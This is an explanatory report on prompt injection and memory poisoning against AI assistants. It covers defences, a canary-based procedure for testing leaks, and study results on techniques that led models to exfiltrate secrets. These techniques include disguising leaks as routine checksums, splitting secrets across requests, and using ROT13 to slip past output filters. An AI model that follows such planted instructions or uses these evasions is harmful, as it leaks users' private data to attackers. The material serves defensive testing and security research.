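There is a decent argument for calling it a safety issue. The assistant wrote to its own user's account with a tool it had permission to use, and no password or access check failed. The fault lies in the model's judgement, which varies from one run to the next, so developers have no single line of code to correct and instead use training to make the fault less likely. A false memory that someone is an astronaut also discloses no private data.

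On the other side, memory poisoning lets an outsider change stored data in someone else's account without permission, which would be considered a security flaw in a banking app. Microsoft (2026) and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both treat it as an attack technique. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to make assistants remember a company as, for example, a trusted source. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies wanted publicity, not private data, and the results varied by assistant. *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, by jcmunera, reports that Cisco researchers compromised the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that Anthropic itself released a fix in version 2.1.50.

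The case for treating memory injection as a security issue is stronger. "Safety issue" describes how the flaw has to be repaired, but it is a poor guide to the danger. OpenAI closed the memory report in May 2024, and in June Rehberger stole data by combining the flaw with a way of sending data out that OpenAI already knew about. Someone securing an assistant should therefore test whether documents can write to its memory, because a vendor that classifies such reports as safety issues may never publish an advisory.

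### Defences and their gaps

The most direct defence is to ask the user to confirm each write to memory. In the data that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT created 1,966 memories unprompted for 65 people, so confirmation would have added about 30 questions per person, which seems bearable. As with Zapier's confirmations, the question has to come from the application, not the model. But people may approve a false entry that sounds plausible, and there is no obvious moment to ask when the software keeps rewriting a summary in the background. Confirmation also doesn't stop an attack like Paul's, which reads data without writing to memory.

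Another approach records where each memory came from and limits what it can authorise. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a design that records the origin when the memory is written and prevents later changes to that record. Against four published attacks on eight models, none of 1,152 attempts produced a harmful action, compared with 38.2 percent without the defence. Ordinary tasks succeeded just as often with the defence as without it. Planted memories still biased the assistant's answers because the design blocks only consequential actions. Anyone adopting it would have to treat including an image in an answer as a consequential action, or the SpAIware attack could still work.

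The record also has to trace each entry back to its original source. In Tenable's attack, ChatGPT wrote the entry on instructions from SearchGPT, which had got them from a blog comment, so a record that named only the last writer would look normal. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes a similar point about cryptographic signatures, which prove that an authorised component wrote an entry but not that the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write can therefore sign false entries.

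Claude's instructions, by contrast, tell it never to store "verbatim commands", such as one to fetch a certain site on every message. This may be working, since Rehberger found it harder to plant instructions than facts in reasoning models. But the rule doesn't cover false facts, and an attacker can rewrite a command as a preference. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. When they tested written rules, a carefully tuned set cut the success rate for planting false preferences and beliefs in GPT-5.5 from 99.8 to 1.2 percent, but an attack adapted to the rules raised it to 15.2 percent. On Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6.2 to 64.6 percent.

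A developer can instead have a model screen memories, though this also blocks some harmless ones. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested several such filters on ordinary, attack-free conversations. One filter, which judged memories as the assistant retrieved them, withheld at least one memory for 14.9 percent of questions. An audit of 50 sampled removals found good reason for only 2. Accuracy did not measurably fall, although the experiment could have missed a change of a few points.

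Users can also review their memories and delete what looks wrong, as both Microsoft and Rehberger advise, but this can't recover data that has already been sent. It works best where the list is complete. Anthropic says Claude's topic list shows everything Claude remembers, while OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may leave details out. In both products, a memory saved from a hostile document can remain after the user deletes the chat in which the document appeared. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option deletes neither the memory nor the chat, and the user should delete both, since memory can also draw on old chats.

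The last option is to open suspicious material in a chat without memory. Anthropic says that Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it, which protects against attempts to extract memories or plant false ones. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can use existing ones, and so could leak them, unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and memory may draw on it. Neither mode protects what the user types or uploads in the chat itself, and both help only if the user suspects the document before opening it.

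## Testing whether an assistant leaks

An inventory lists the leaks that are possible, and a vendor's fix may or may not close them. To find out whether an assistant leaks in practice, someone has to attack it and watch what it sends. Researchers who do this in the laboratory use similar methods, which a reviewer can combine into one procedure:

1. Invent a secret, such as a random account code, and put it where the assistant keeps private data. Testers call this a canary. It should appear nowhere else, so that finding it in an outgoing request can only mean a leak. An assistant with several stores of private data needs a different canary in each.
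2. Write a web page or email containing an instruction to send the secret to a server that the tester controls. Make a clean copy without the instruction.
3. In a fresh conversation, give the assistant an ordinary task that involves the hostile page, such as summarising it. Do the same with the clean copy.
4. Record everything that goes out, including tool calls and the data in them, pages fetched, images loaded and messages sent. Record new memories too, and watch a second conversation in case one of them causes a leak there.
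5. Repeat each pair many times, because results vary between identical runs, as they did in Rehberger's test of Claude's memory.
6. Change the wording of the instruction and its place on the page, and start again.

Comparing runs on a hostile page with runs on a clean copy shows whether the hostile text caused the leak. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) counts a trial as a successful attack only if the assistant leaks the secret with the hostile page and keeps it with the clean one. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) subtracts the clean leak rate from the hostile one. If an assistant leaked in 12 of 100 hostile runs and 2 of 100 clean ones, the leak rate attributed to the attack would be 10 percentage points.

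Recording what the assistant sends is the hardest step in testing a commercial product. In a laboratory, the tools can be mock-ups that log each call and send nothing, but an outside tester can't see the requests that ChatGPT makes from OpenAI's servers. The tester's own server can log only the requests that reach it, so to detect uploads to an approved site, the tester also needs an account there to receive them.

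Searching the log for the canary can also miss a leak, because the model may have reversed or encoded the canary, or described private information in its own words. Alpay and Alpay therefore treat a canary in the log as proof of a leak, but they don't conclude that the assistant is safe if the search finds nothing.

### Why reading the answer is not enough

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that automatically previews any web address it is given, adding the page's title, description and text to its context. An attacker can put instructions in the description, which visitors don't normally see. The assistant used qwen2.5:7b, a small model run on the researchers' own equipment, and the user always asked it to summarise the page.

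The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 percent (the abstract gives about 89). The answer looked harmless in 95 percent of these successful attacks, so someone who read only the answers would have caught about 21 of the 423. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted that server.

The test favoured the attacker because the secret was in plain view in the context and the developer's instructions explained little beyond how to call tools. The 88 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for current products. The 95 percent figure is more useful because it concerns where the evidence of a leak appears, and any assistant that can make requests while writing a summary could leak in the same way.

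In half of the runs, the instructions told the model to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. The first request contained secret data in 26.3 percent of these runs, compared with 96.7 percent when the model sent the secret whole. Some of that drop came from failed attacks, since the share of runs with any request to the attacker's server also fell, from about 99 to 77 percent. But a filter that looks for a complete secret in each request would miss pieces sent separately. Testers should combine all the requests from a session before searching them.

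### Plain attacks and disguised ones

Rahman and Kim gave a simulated agent a secret token and a rule that it could send the token only to one trusted site. They tried ten plainly worded kinds of attack, 20 times each. More capable models leaked the token less often, with rates of 19.5 percent for the small Llama 3.1 8B, 10 percent for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-4o.

The result for GPT-4o did not hold when Rahman and Kim changed the wording to disguise the leak as a routine part of the job, for example by presenting the token as a checksum that the summary had to include. Across eight disguised versions, GPT-4o leaked in 40 percent of trials, and two of the versions worked every time. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often than in the plain trials. The exception, Mistral 7B, had already leaked in 26 percent of the plain trials.

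Small changes in wording made a large difference. Five paraphrases of the checksum attack had success rates from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 52 percent. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have about a 96 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Inventing a new pretext that worked was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13, and none succeeded in any of 130 trials. If they had started with those, they might have concluded that GPT-4o was safe. A tester should therefore start with published attacks that have worked and reword them.

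The wording of the confidentiality rule also mattered:

- With no rule, GPT-4o leaked in 38.1 percent of the disguised trials.
- With an ordinary rule against disclosing the token, it leaked in 31.9 percent.
- With a rule that listed forbidden actions, such as signing or encoding, and banned sending the token "in any form", it never leaked in 120 trials.
- When the rule kept the list but dropped "in any form", the rate was 48.8 percent.

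The first two figures may differ only by chance, since two runs with identical settings gave 31.9 and 40 percent. That variation is too small to explain the gap between 0 and 48.8 percent. A rule that depends on three words is easy to try, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

Rahman and Kim also put some of the disguised attacks on public web pages and asked the ChatGPT product to summarise them. It didn't leak in any of the 48 valid trials, even though GPT-4o leaked up to 100 percent of the time when given the same attacks through the developer interface. They don't know why. The product may use a different model, stricter instructions, a filter on fetched pages or a separate injection detector.

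They didn't test connected services, and their scoring may also have helped. In the product test, they counted a leak only if the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. That kind of check missed 95 percent of the leaks in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, redirected ChatGPT from the user's task in 121 of 168 attempts with one technique and 4 of 136 with another. Those figures count hijacked tasks, not leaks. In a separate demonstration against ChatGPT in February 2026, a fictitious user's birthday reached the researchers' server inside a web address. OpenAI had described its address check the month before, so such checks are worth testing even when the vendor has documented them.

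### What counts as a success

Two attack success rates can differ simply because the researchers counted different events. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) used both a strict and a loose definition of a successful attack. They hid instructions in README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. An agent installing software is supposed to follow the README, so a line about copying a private file to a server can pass for another setup step.

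In the main experiment, Kao and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 500 real README files. They counted an attack as successful only when the private data reached an outside server. The agent sent the data in up to 85 percent of trials. In a second experiment, they gave four models simulated functions and counted an attack as successful whenever a model called one that would have leaked data. The success rates ranged from 46 to 79 percent.

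Kao and colleagues warn that the two sets of figures can't be compared. Another agent they tried, OpenDevin, found the private file and wrote a correct command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection. The attack succeeded under the loose definition but failed under the strict one. The loose definition is better for judging a model, while someone deciding whether to deploy the whole system needs the strict one.

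Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people to review some of the files, and none recognised the hidden instructions as an attack. But the participants were looking for unclear writing, not security problems. The result suggests that it is risky to rely on users to notice something odd, though security reviewers might do better.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose that an assistant leaks with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

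*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 48 trials, this gives a bound of about 6 percent. ChatGPT leaked nothing in those trials, but it could still leak in one of every 17 attempts of the same kind. Rahman and Kim give 7.4 percent because they used a two-sided interval. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. Bringing it below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a leak.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques succeeded 1 percent of the time in Anthropic's tests, and calls this a "meaningful risk". That rate is high for an assistant that reads strangers' messages all day, because the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent attacks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

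The number of attempts matters just as much when reading a developer's own results. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of 17.8 percent for a single attempt against an agent operating a computer screen. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A buyer who saw only the coding result would underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer screen.

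These figures also show a weakness in the 63 percent calculation, which assumes that exposures are independent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the attacker would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight attempts, not 200. The assistant evidently withstands repeated attempts in some scenarios and fails quickly in others. When exposures tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one leak in 100 exposures is lower than 63 percent, though an attacker who learns from each failure raises it again.

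Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

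The zero in the browser test needs an upper bound, as ChatGPT's 48 trials did. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, that bound would be a 2.3 percent success rate, but they aren't, and nobody has such a sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, still records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor benefits from such a finding because it sells security services, but Anthropic also has an interest in low numbers.

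### Which defences made a difference

Lan and colleagues measured leak rates with and without particular defences, as did Rahman and Kim. Their set-ups differ, so the rates below can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | Leak rate without it | Leak rate with it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the developer's instructions | 100% | 66.7% | Lan and colleagues |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% | Lan and colleagues |
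| Training the model to ignore injections (SecAlign) | 21.2% | 32.5% | Rahman and Kim |
| Filter for the secret, in encodings it can decode | 56.7% | 0% | Rahman and Kim |
| The same filter, with other encodings | 33.3% | 33.3% | Rahman and Kim |
| Allowlist of sites | 100% | 0% | Lan and colleagues |
| Separate planner and reader | 21.2% | 0% | Rahman and Kim |

SecAlign, a published training method, probably didn't make the model worse, since the difference is within the variation between identical runs. It worked as intended against a plain injection, cutting compliance from 20 of 20 trials to none, but it didn't help against the disguised attacks. Opus 5's results suggest that a leading developer can achieve much more with training and other safeguards, but those results come from different attacks on a far stronger model.

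Detectors are separate programs or models that inspect a page before the assistant acts on it. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, sign or encode a secret. It flagged all 80 disguised attacks and none of the clean pages, but the test favored the detector because the question described the attack. When Kao and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a README file was safe, it flagged 90 percent of the files with hidden instructions, but 30 percent when the instructions were one link away. A conventional scanner for prompt injection flagged 30 percent of the hostile files and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so its warnings did not help distinguish between them.

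Filters on outgoing data have a similar weakness. Rahman and Kim's filter could decode several encodings and stopped every leak that used them, but it missed every leak in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Lan and colleagues' filters for keywords and random-looking strings let nothing through, but the model tried to send data far less often when the filters were on. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't affect how often the model tries, so those results are hard to interpret.

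An allowlist can block a leak without recognising the secret or the attack. In Lan and colleagues' test, the model tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. But the attacker's site was not on the list, so the test didn't cover the methods that have got around such limits in real products, such as spelling out the secret with approved addresses or uploading it to an approved site. An allowlist also blocks legitimate traffic, so it suits a company's internal assistant better than one that browses the web.

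The defence in the last row of the table keeps untrusted text from choosing actions. It is a simplified version of CaMeL, a design published in 2025. The work is divided between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and the secret and decides which tools to call, but it never receives the web page. The reader summarises the page without access to the secret. A hostile page can still make the reader write a false summary, but it can't make the planner send anything. The full CaMeL design adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES.

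This defence reduces the number of tasks the assistant completes. In Rahman and Kim's test, 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages were satisfactory, but summarising is an easy case because the planner can choose the steps without knowing what the page contains. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", the planner can't choose the steps until it has read the email. Rahman and Kim note that CaMeL's own evaluation found a substantially larger drop in completed tasks when they depended on content in this way.

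A strict allowlist is probably the best place to start for an assistant that needs only a few known destinations. Separating the planner from the reader makes more sense for an assistant that must visit arbitrary sites but performs predictable tasks. Neither suits a general assistant that does whatever the user's mail requires. Developers there still depend heavily on training and detectors, and test results for those are only as good as the attacks used.

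### Attacks outside the laboratory

Laboratory leak rates measure how often an assistant leaks data when it encounters hostile content. A user's actual risk also depends on how often the assistant encounters such content, which none of these experiments measures. An assistant that leaks in only 0.1 percent of attacks would still leak data about once a day if attackers sent it a thousand hostile emails daily.

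Criminals also choose their targets and methods differently from researchers. They can save a new technique for a valuable victim and reword an attack until it works. But they usually have to guess which assistant the victim uses and what it can access, whereas Lan and colleagues placed the secret in the context themselves.

In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals are developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents, and some phishing emails already target the recipient's assistant. Neither development shows how often such attacks succeed, and thefts may go unnoticed and unreported.
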